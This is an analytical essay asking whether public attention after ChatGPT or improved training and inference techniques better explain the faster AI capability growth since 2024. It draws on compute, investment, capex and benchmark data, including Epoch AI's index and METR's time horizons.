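# Public attention and better techniques as causes of faster AI progress

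## The two explanations and the measures used to test them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found this acceleration on three of the four measures it examined. One main explanation is that public attention to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought money, chips and people into AI development, which then sped up. The other is that developers found better ways to train models and to get useful work out of trained models.

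According to the attention explanation, public attention persuades investors and company boards that AI will be profitable, so they fund it. Developers spend the money on chips, data and staff, which let them build better models. The explanation fails if any of these steps doesn't happen. For instance, investors may have decided to fund AI before the public noticed it, or developers may use the new chips to serve customers instead of training new models.

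The technique explanation is that someone finds a better method, which lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips, data and staff. OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to be an example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that GPT-5 beats the older GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), even though OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5.

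The two explanations are hard to compare because public attention affects a model only indirectly, by changing what developers put into it, and techniques are one of the things they put in. Finding and testing a technique takes money for researchers and computer time, so a better technique may itself be a result of public attention. It may also have come from people who were already working on it before ChatGPT, with money they already had.

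### What goes into a model

Bengio and colleagues name three drivers of capability: compute, data and algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It has grown about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from, some of which is now machine-made. Training datasets have grown about 2.5x a year. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts it during training.

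The three overlap. Processing a larger dataset takes more operations, so the compute figure already includes growth in the amount of data. Better data, such as a dataset with the junk filtered out, instead lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Many analysts therefore use two quantities, training compute and efficiency progress. Efficiency progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Neither quantity includes staff, so researchers count only through the methods and data they produce.

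Developers first pre-train a model, teaching it to predict text or other data. This stage usually takes the most compute, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Everything after that is called post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can tell whether an answer is right.

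Capability extraction means getting more useful performance out of a pre-trained model. It includes post-training, better prompts, tools such as web search, and more inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to answer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, combine post-training with more inference compute. Post-training by reinforcement learning teaches them to write out long working before they answer, and this working uses inference compute every time. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs.

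### Effective compute

To add compute and efficiency together, researchers use a quantity called effective compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains it with a graph. Put training compute on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and capability on the vertical axis. Models built with one set of methods then lie roughly along a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, since the same capability now takes less compute. If it takes a third as much, the efficiency gain is 3, and a developer who keeps the old budget gets a model that would have cost three times as much compute under the old methods. So:

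effective compute = efficiency gain since a reference date × training compute

Suppose that training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x. Effective compute then grows 12x. How much of that is due to compute? The raw factors give no sensible answer: 4x alone adds 3 units to a starting value of 1, 3x alone adds 2, and together they add 11, which leaves 6 units that belong to neither. Logarithms remove the problem because they turn the product into a sum:

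ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099

Compute accounts for 1.386 / 2.485 of the logarithmic growth, or about 56%, and efficiency accounts for the other 44%. Logarithms also suit the subject because, under scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a similar, predictable amount.

The split is only as accurate as the two growth rates, and the rate for efficiency is uncertain. The newsletter essay puts it at about 10x a year, a guess with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. If compute still grows 4x a year, compute's share is 38% at the central guess, 67% if efficiency grows 2x, and 26% if it grows 50x.

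Some problems would remain even with better data. The graph is based on the assumption that the line keeps its slope when it moves, but some methods make it steeper, so that a large model benefits more than a small one (a scale-dependent improvement). When developers then train larger models, measured efficiency rises even if nobody has discovered anything that year, and it is unclear whether to attribute the gain to the method or the extra compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different error. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the efficiency gain looks huge, but distillation does not by itself take the developer beyond what the larger model could do. The formula also has no term for inference compute. If a reasoning model does better because it works longer on each question, the improvement can be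 mistaken for a large gain in training efficiency, when part of the computation has moved from training to inference.

### Contributions and counterfactuals

Economists call this kind of division growth accounting. It measures how much each input contributed to the growth that happened. It does not show what would have happened if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, although people often read it that way, and the answers to the two questions can differ greatly.

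In the same example, if training compute would still have grown 3x a year without ChatGPT because companies had already planned larger models, effective compute would have grown 9x instead of 12x. Attention would then account for about 12% of the logarithmic growth, even though compute supplied 56% of it. If attention also caused half of the efficiency progress (in logarithmic terms), growth without ChatGPT would drop to about 5.2x a year, and attention's share would rise to 34%. In both cases, compute supplies 56% of the growth and efficiency 44%. These figures are invented, but they show that crediting or dismissing attention requires evidence about what investors and researchers would otherwise have done, which no breakdown of inputs contains.

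Records of existing models are not enough to settle even a more modest counterfactual. The newsletter essay gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. The data don't show how good it would have been with ten times the compute and only the techniques of the time. A laboratory with enough money could run that experiment, but nobody can rerun the years after November 2022.

### Two measures of capability

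Answering either question requires a measure of capability that stays useful for years. A single benchmark doesn't stay useful that long, because once the best models score close to the maximum, their scores no longer distinguish between them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. Models that took several of the benchmarks link them together, and a statistical fit estimates a capability C for each model, along with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

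expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

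The fit uses only benchmark scores, with no assumptions about training compute or release dates, so an analyst can compare the index with compute without circular reasoning. The index has no natural unit. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number", and equal steps on the scale are equal only because of the formula. A different formula could stretch one part of the scale and bend a straight trend. The early values are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, GPT-4 has a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-4 is the starting point of the older trend of 6 points a year, which Epoch compares with the 14 points a year of reasoning models.

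METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called *time horizon*, which has a more intuitive unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each human task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. It also doesn't mean that the model has even odds on every task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of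 Frontier AI Models*.

The time horizon is most reliable for estimating the slope of the long-run trend, because its values span several orders of magnitude and a twofold error for one model hardly matters. One of the measure's main developers makes this argument in a note for METR (2026), but is much less confident about individual values. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. The interval for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, which led Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, to suggest that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. METR now treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

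Unfortunately, the scale is least reliable for recent models, where a change of pace would have to show. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models by less. Most of the longer tasks also lack human timings, so a consistent error in METR's estimates of their length would distort the measured acceleration of 2025.

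METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. On tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. That would be a serious objection to using the chart to forecast automated research. It matters less for comparing earlier and later models on the same tasks, although the gap between test and real-world performance could have changed over time.

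### What would favour each explanation

If attention caused the faster progress, growth in spending should speed up first. Growth in training compute should follow once the new data centres are running, and capability growth should speed up last, after developers have trained models on the new chips. The gains should also be fairly broad, since extra training compute tends to help on many kinds of task. A one-off jump is harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers whether Anthropic's Mythos model marked a faster pace, and notes that an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain might explain it.

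Even if spending sped up before capability did, this would not prove that public attention caused the faster progress. Companies order data centres years ahead, based on what they expect models to do, and many developers and investors use scaling laws to guide these decisions. Spending could therefore speed up first because investors expected better models, with or without public enthusiasm.

If better techniques explain the acceleration, capability should start rising faster when a new method arrives, while compute stays on its old trend. Models that use the method should also outperform models of the same period that don't, especially on tasks that suit it. Reasoning models partly fit this prediction. Epoch found acceleration on three measures that lean towards mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy, while a fourth index, built from WeirdML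 results, showed none. But developers also increased inference compute in the same few months, so the new method was not the only change. Even a clearer result would not show who paid to develop the method.

Anthropic's internal data match the predicted pattern more closely. METR examined the data between August and October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. METR was sure that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It very tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own development work, through which one improvement in technique can speed up the next. However, Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and removed most of the evidence that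 METR considered most useful.

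## From public attention to money and computing power

Clearly, ChatGPT drew a huge audience and spending on AI later rose enormously. It is much harder to show that the money made developers scale up their models faster than before, because the computing power used for the largest models was already growing four- or fivefold a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The reception of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, spreading faster than personal computers or the internet had.

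OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about as much as the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP Google had used for its PaLM model in April 2022. The public had not seen a free chat window before with a model that OpenAI had trained by RLHF to follow instructions. Public interest therefore grew much more than the technology improved. This makes the release a fairly good test of what attention can do, though an imperfect one, because RLHF is itself a better technique and helped create the attention.

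The large companies reacted within weeks. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had given the public little access to it. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Microsoft had announced a multi-year investment in OpenAI that January, and the press put the amount at $10 billion.

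Microsoft's investment in OpenAI after ChatGPT's release is weaker evidence for the attention explanation than it looks. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022, a month before the release, that the two companies were in advanced talks about further investment. ChatGPT may still have increased the sum or sped up the deal.

Share prices provide some evidence. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, scored listed US companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After the release of ChatGPT, the more exposed companies earned daily excess returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than the less exposed ones. Investors evidently changed their minds fast. But the study is about companies that might use AI, and a higher share price does not by itself add computing power.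 Investors also learned what ChatGPT could do at about the same time as they learned how many people were talking about it, so they may have been responding to its abilities rather than to the public attention.

Chip sales are more direct evidence of an effect on computing power. In May 2023 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, forecast quarterly revenue of about $11 billion, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If ChatGPT had an early effect on computing power, that surge is the most likely sign of it.

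### Investors moved money before they added it

Stanford HAI's total for corporate AI investment includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private funding rounds and public offerings. The yearly figures, in billions of US dollars, don't look much like a response to ChatGPT:

| Year | Total corporate AI investment | Of which private investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103.3 | 58.2 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 73.8 |
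| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 |

The total peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and did not pass that peak until 2025. In 2023, the first full year after the release, it was lower than in any year since 2019. A decline in mergers and acquisitions accounts for more than half of the fall from 2021 to 2023. Companies in most industries were making fewer acquisitions at the time, as interest rates rose.

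Private investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, according to the 2024 edition of the AI Index. That was nearly eight times as much as in 2022, while total private AI investment fell. Generative AI's share of the total seems to have risen from about 3% to about a quarter, and private investment in the rest of AI must have fallen by something like $30 billion. For 2025, Stanford HAI gives $170.9 billion for generative AI, about half of all private AI investment. It puts that year's growth at over 200%, so the 2024 figure can't have been more than about $57 billion. The editions revise their data, so these comparisons are rough.

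ChatGPT's first visible effect on outside investors was therefore on where they put their money. Attention may still have added to the total, since AI funding might have fallen further without it. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025), which republishes the generative AI series, warns that interest rates and investor sentiment can move the figures and that one large deal can cause a spike.

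By 2025 investors were clearly adding money as well. Private investment outside generative AI came to about $174 billion, more than all private AI investment in 2021. Much of the new money came through very large deals. There were 28 private deals above $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, and OpenAI alone raised $40 billion. The category that includes AI infrastructure and model development received $143 billion.

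Our World in Data notes that the generative AI series excludes publicly traded companies and everything that firms spend internally on research and infrastructure. These omissions are a bigger problem, because the series would not change even if Google doubled its AI budget.

### The big technology companies

Companies report that internal spending as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spend the most. Together with Oracle, they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

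Their spending was growing quickly long before ChatGPT, mainly because of cloud computing. According to Voronoi, an infographics site and not a very strong source, the combined capex of the first four rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020, or about 32% a year.

Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) provides a better count for later years, giving $406 billion for the four companies in 2023 and 2024 together. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or 84% of their spending in all of 2024. These figures imply about $250 billion in 2024 and $156 billion in 2023. Capex rose by about 60% in 2024, after growing perhaps 15 to 20% a year between 2020 and 2023. The earlier rate is approximate because the two sources count differently.

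Capital spending (capex) has kept rising, and the four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds Oracle and finds that the five companies' combined capex has grown about 70% a year since March 2023, reaching nearly $500 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used regulatory filings because the companies define capex differently when they talk to investors.

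Capex includes spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is a useful check because Amazon reports that division's revenue and investment separately. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* shows that AWS capex fell gradually as a share of revenue from 2015 to 2023, then rose sharply to over 75% as AWS built far ahead of its sales. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) reports the same imbalance across the large cloud companies, whose capex rose 72% in the year to mid-2025, while their total revenue had been growing about 10% a year.

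The break in capex is real, but it is unclear whether ChatGPT caused it. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, thinks it did. He told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT launched and "AI fever took hold". The timing is consistent with this, because a board that changed its plans in early 2023 would have paid most of the bills in 2024. But it is also consistent with a reaction to GPT-4, a much more capable model that OpenAI released less than four months after ChatGPT. Yearly accounts can't separate the effect of public attention to ChatGPT from the effect of what GPT-4 could do.

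Capital spending also takes time to turn into computing power. The shortages in 2025 were in advanced packaging (the step that joins chips and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

### When revenue became a reason to invest

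AI sales in 2023 could not have justified these sums. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. It rose to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025, and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

Revenue can replace public attention as the reason to spend on computing. Once customers pay enough to cover the chips, a developer no longer needs investors who are excited about AI. Anthropic has come close to this point only recently. Its computing cost $2.5 billion in 2024, according to the AI Index, or over six dollars per dollar of revenue. In 2025 it cost $6.8 billion, or about $1.50 per dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), or about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Its operating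 loss shrank from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $693 million in that half-year.

Most of the revenue figures in circulation are less reliable than these. They are run rates, which a company calculates by taking its sales over a short period, often a month, and scaling them up to a full year (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's run rate was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It reached $81 billion on 31 October 2026. For a company growing this fast, a run rate is well above what it has earned. Anthropic's was $71 billion at the end of September, whereas its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year.

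Auditors do not check run rates, but US rules require audited annual accounts in a share offering, so an outside auditor has checked Anthropic's yearly figures up to 2025. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the US regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has not judged the accuracy of the prospectus. Less information is available for OpenAI, which has filed to go public but has not yet listed, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Stanford HAI used company statements and press reports to put OpenAI's revenue at $25 billion a year in early 2026, and advises readers to treat such figures as a sign of direction rather than a precise amount.

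Despite these doubts, the order of events is fairly clear. Expectations drove investment in 2023 and 2024, revenue became a serious argument for it during 2025, and by 2026 investors were judging companies by their revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 shares in Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon rose on strong cloud growth, while Meta's fell sharply because investors focused on its spending plans. Investors were more pessimistic in October. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reported that the four big spenders lost $900 billion of market value in one day, and suggested that investors were weighing the cost of capital against the return for the first time since ChatGPT's release.

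Companies did not cut their data-centre plans when enthusiasm fell in October, which is limited evidence that the spending no longer depended on it. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Amazon reaffirmed its $220 billion plan and that Alphabet kept an outlook of up to $205 billion. Customer demand helped justify the spending, as Google's cloud sales had more than doubled in a year, Microsoft's Azure had grown 48% and AWS 39%. However, it is still early, and plans for 2026 were nearly complete by October. Google, Meta and Amazon each spent more cash than they took in that quarter, so they now depend more on outside investors than they did when their own profits covered the cost.

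ChatGPT's public release taught businesses that such products existed, but its fame only partly explains AI revenue. Khaleej Times attributes Anthropic's growth mainly to demand for Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Customers pay for the tool because it works, so to the extent that sales now pay for chips, better models are helping to fund computing power as well as resulting from it.

### Whether training compute sped up

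Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew about 4.2x a year from 2018 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. For the largest language models, training compute grew about 5x a year from mid-2020. A later Epoch AI estimate also put growth at about 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

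Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 41% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Developers have to pay for the extra chips and time, but some of the gain in chip speed would have come anyway because chipmakers also serve other customers.

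Epoch AI also looked for a change of pace. It fitted two trends to language models, a steady exponential and one that could jump and change slope at whichever date fitted best. That date was November 2022, but the result isn't strong support for the attention explanation. The 90% interval for the break ran from January 2018 to November 2023, and the fitted growth after it was 71x a year, with an interval from about 4x to almost 10,000x. The steady trend also scored better on Epoch AI's statistical criterion, which penalises a model for extra parameters. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on only the ten largest language models, the best-fitting break was a slowdown in June 2020.

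The data in this test end 18 months after ChatGPT, which may be too early to detect an effect, because turning a funding decision into a working cluster can take months or years. In the fastest well-known case, xAI says it built its Colossus cluster in 122 days in 2024, using an existing factory building. New sites take much longer. OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle in September 2025 for capacity that starts only in 2027, at least 15 months later. The Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, plans its investment through 2029. Training then adds some months, so money that investors committed in early 2023 would mostly show up in models from 2024 or 2025.

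Epoch AI's database, which runs to September 2025, allows a rough check over a longer period. The largest known training run for a language model used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 (GPT-3), 2.7 × 10^24 by November 2022, and 5 × 10^26 by July 2025 (xAI's Grok 4). The record grew 2.4x a year before ChatGPT and 7.4x a year after it, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

Nearly all of the difference comes from one model, GPT-4, which was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI released it in March 2023, after ChatGPT, but had finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT was public. If GPT-4 marks the end of the earlier period, growth was 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, so there was no acceleration. This comparison is crude because it uses only a few record-holders, but it makes sense to count GPT-4 in the earlier period, since public attention to ChatGPT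 could not have affected how much computing power OpenAI used to train it.

GPT-4 also fit the old trend. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4x to 5x a year, Epoch AI gets 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4's release in March 2023. The same method gives 4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's release of Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that model used 5 × 10^25.

The record-holding models give some support to the attention explanation. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and its Grok 3 and Grok 4 are the two largest training runs in the database. Without them, the record would have been OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth since GPT-4 would have been about 3.2x a year instead of close to 4x. xAI might not exist without the boom, but in its absence OpenAI or Google might have bought the same chips and trained something just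 as large.

As of 2026, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Developers publish little about their runs, so there may be larger ones that Epoch AI can't estimate.

Training runs only kept to their old trend, and part of the money went to serving customers instead. According to the AI Index, about half of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI spent on computing in 2025 went to inference. Epoch AI argues that the top laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and much of the rest presumably runs other companies' products.

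### Whether money kept the trend going

Defenders of the attention explanation can reasonably reply that training compute grows steadily only if someone agrees to pay for it, since each year's run costs far more than the last. If investors had stayed as cautious as they were in 2022, growth might have slowed, which would mean that public attention kept the trend steady.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown about 2.4x a year since 2016. At that rate, if a leading run costs $50 million now, a leading run will cost $120 million in a year and about $1.7 billion in four years. A research department can perhaps get $50 million by promising an interesting result, but to get $1.7 billion it needs a board that expects a business to come of it, and in 2022 there was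 hardly any such business to point to.

Lengthening training runs will also stop helping before long. If runs take three months and their length grows 1.53x a year, they will take over 16 months after four years, and their chips and methods will be out of date by the time they finish. Once developers stop lengthening runs, the number of chips has to grow nearly 3x a year instead of 1.69x to keep training compute on the same path, so the cost of staying on trend rises faster.

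Epoch AI found that growth in frontier training compute had already slowed once, after about 2018. A plausible explanation, which Epoch AI offers tentatively, is that early researchers had been using only a small part of the hardware available to them and could scale up cheaply. Training runs above about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters. If growth slowed when runs first became expensive, it could have slowed again when they began to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

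This argument is more convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Those four together spent about $94 billion on capex in 2020, so a $1.7 billion run would have taken less than 2% of that. They could afford to stay on the trend with or without public excitement, and Google trained PaLM, one of the largest models of its time, before ChatGPT came out. But they may have lacked a reason to hurry, as Google's reluctance to release LaMDA suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic depended on what investors believed, and Anthropic's entire 2023 revenue would not have paid for the $50 million run in the example.

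The reply is therefore strongest as the claim that attention kept the start-ups funded and competition from them kept the large companies spending. That is plausible, but the compute data can't confirm it, because the data would look the same if the trend had continued without the attention.

The reply also doesn't explain why progress sped up. If attention only kept training compute on its earlier trend, models became better than they would otherwise have been, but this would not make them improve faster after 2024 than before. To explain the faster pace, we need a cause that itself sped up. The size of the largest training run is a poor candidate, but total spending sped up, and so did chip purchases for a time, so extra money could have contributed by funding more experiments, post-training or inference compute.

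Money cannot sustain the trend indefinitely either. According to Epoch AI, the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, more slowly than the training compute of the largest language models. The largest training runs can outgrow the total only by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had the revenue and funding to do that so far. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the world's capacity that they can grow only as fast as chip production does. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

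The table compares yearly growth factors before and after ChatGPT, calculated from the figures above. The investment rates depend heavily on the years chosen. For example, total corporate investment grew 1.87x a year from 2019 to its peak in 2021, faster than in any comparable period since.

| Quantity | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total corporate AI investment | 1.35x (2019–2022) | 1.32x (2022–2025) | Stanford HAI |
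| Private AI investment | 1.25x (2019–2022) | 1.45x (2022–2025) | Stanford HAI |
| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 1.32x (2015–2020) | 1.67x (2023–2026, with company plans for 2026) | Voronoi before; Platformonomics and Fitzgerald after |
| Largest known language-model run, by release date | 2.4x (May 2020–November 2022) | 7.4x (November 2022–July 2025) | Epoch AI |
| The same, with GPT-4 as the end of the earlier period | 4.5x (GPT-3 to GPT-4) | 3.9x (GPT-4 to Grok 4) | Epoch AI |

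## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods

The training compute of the largest models grew about as fast after ChatGPT as before it. If nearly all AI progress comes from training compute, this steady growth makes the acceleration since 2024 hard to explain. If better methods supply half or more of the progress, a change in methods could explain the acceleration fairly easily. Existing estimates of compute's share range from a quarter to more than nine tenths. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different models, and some arises because they ask different questions.

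### How researchers separate the two

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so a plain comparison of old and new models mixes the effects of the two. One solution is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. This requires almost no theory, but few models are close to any given level. The alternative is to fit one equation to all the models, with compute and release date as separate variables. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the equation describes the models.

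Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted an equation, adapting a method from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They collected over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use about 231. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, in this case text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a known scaling law:

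L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the release date, so a later model counts as larger and trained on more data than it really was. The size of this increase is their estimate of efficiency progress. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted models they had left out. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those models.

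"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7x a year, or 1.8x to 6.3x across the interval. Its extrapolation from 2014 to 2023 gives better methods the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute, or 6 of 10.3 orders of magnitude.

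Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in models' predictions using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. For each pair of an old and a new model, they switched the factors from their old values to their new ones in every possible order and averaged how much each switch improved the predictions. Between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and GPT-3, greater compute, in the form of larger networks and more data, accounted for 81% of the improvement and better methods for 19%. Starting from a 2018 transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, compute accounted for 93%. Across all the pairs, its share was roughly 60 to 95%. It tended to be higher in later comparisons, probably because developers were increasing compute faster than methods improved.

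The extrapolation to 22,000x deserves some suspicion, because no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000x. The study also covers only pre-training, so it excludes gains from RLHF and other post-training methods, and it can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Epoch AI has since recalculated the uncertainty with updated data and now gives a range of 1.5x to 64x a year, with the same central estimate of roughly 3x.

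The study also cannot show whether methods started to improve faster after ChatGPT, because its data end in 2023. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. They found a pronounced difference only at the start of 2017, and did not consider it strong evidence of a speed-up.

### Frontier models from 2022 to 2025

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cover the period after ChatGPT much better. They used 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their equation is:

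ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log10(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures methods that developers share. The term ν depends on the developer and captures proprietary methods, the "secret sauce" of the title. The term ε is the remainder specific to the individual model. The left-hand side is the score in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0 and 73% is about 1. Benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and converting them to log-odds straightens the curve.

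Ten times as much compute raised a model's score by 0.789 log-odds. For the same compute and developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.692 log-odds higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.88, so the improvement shared across developers was worth 10^0.88, or about 7.5, times as much compute.

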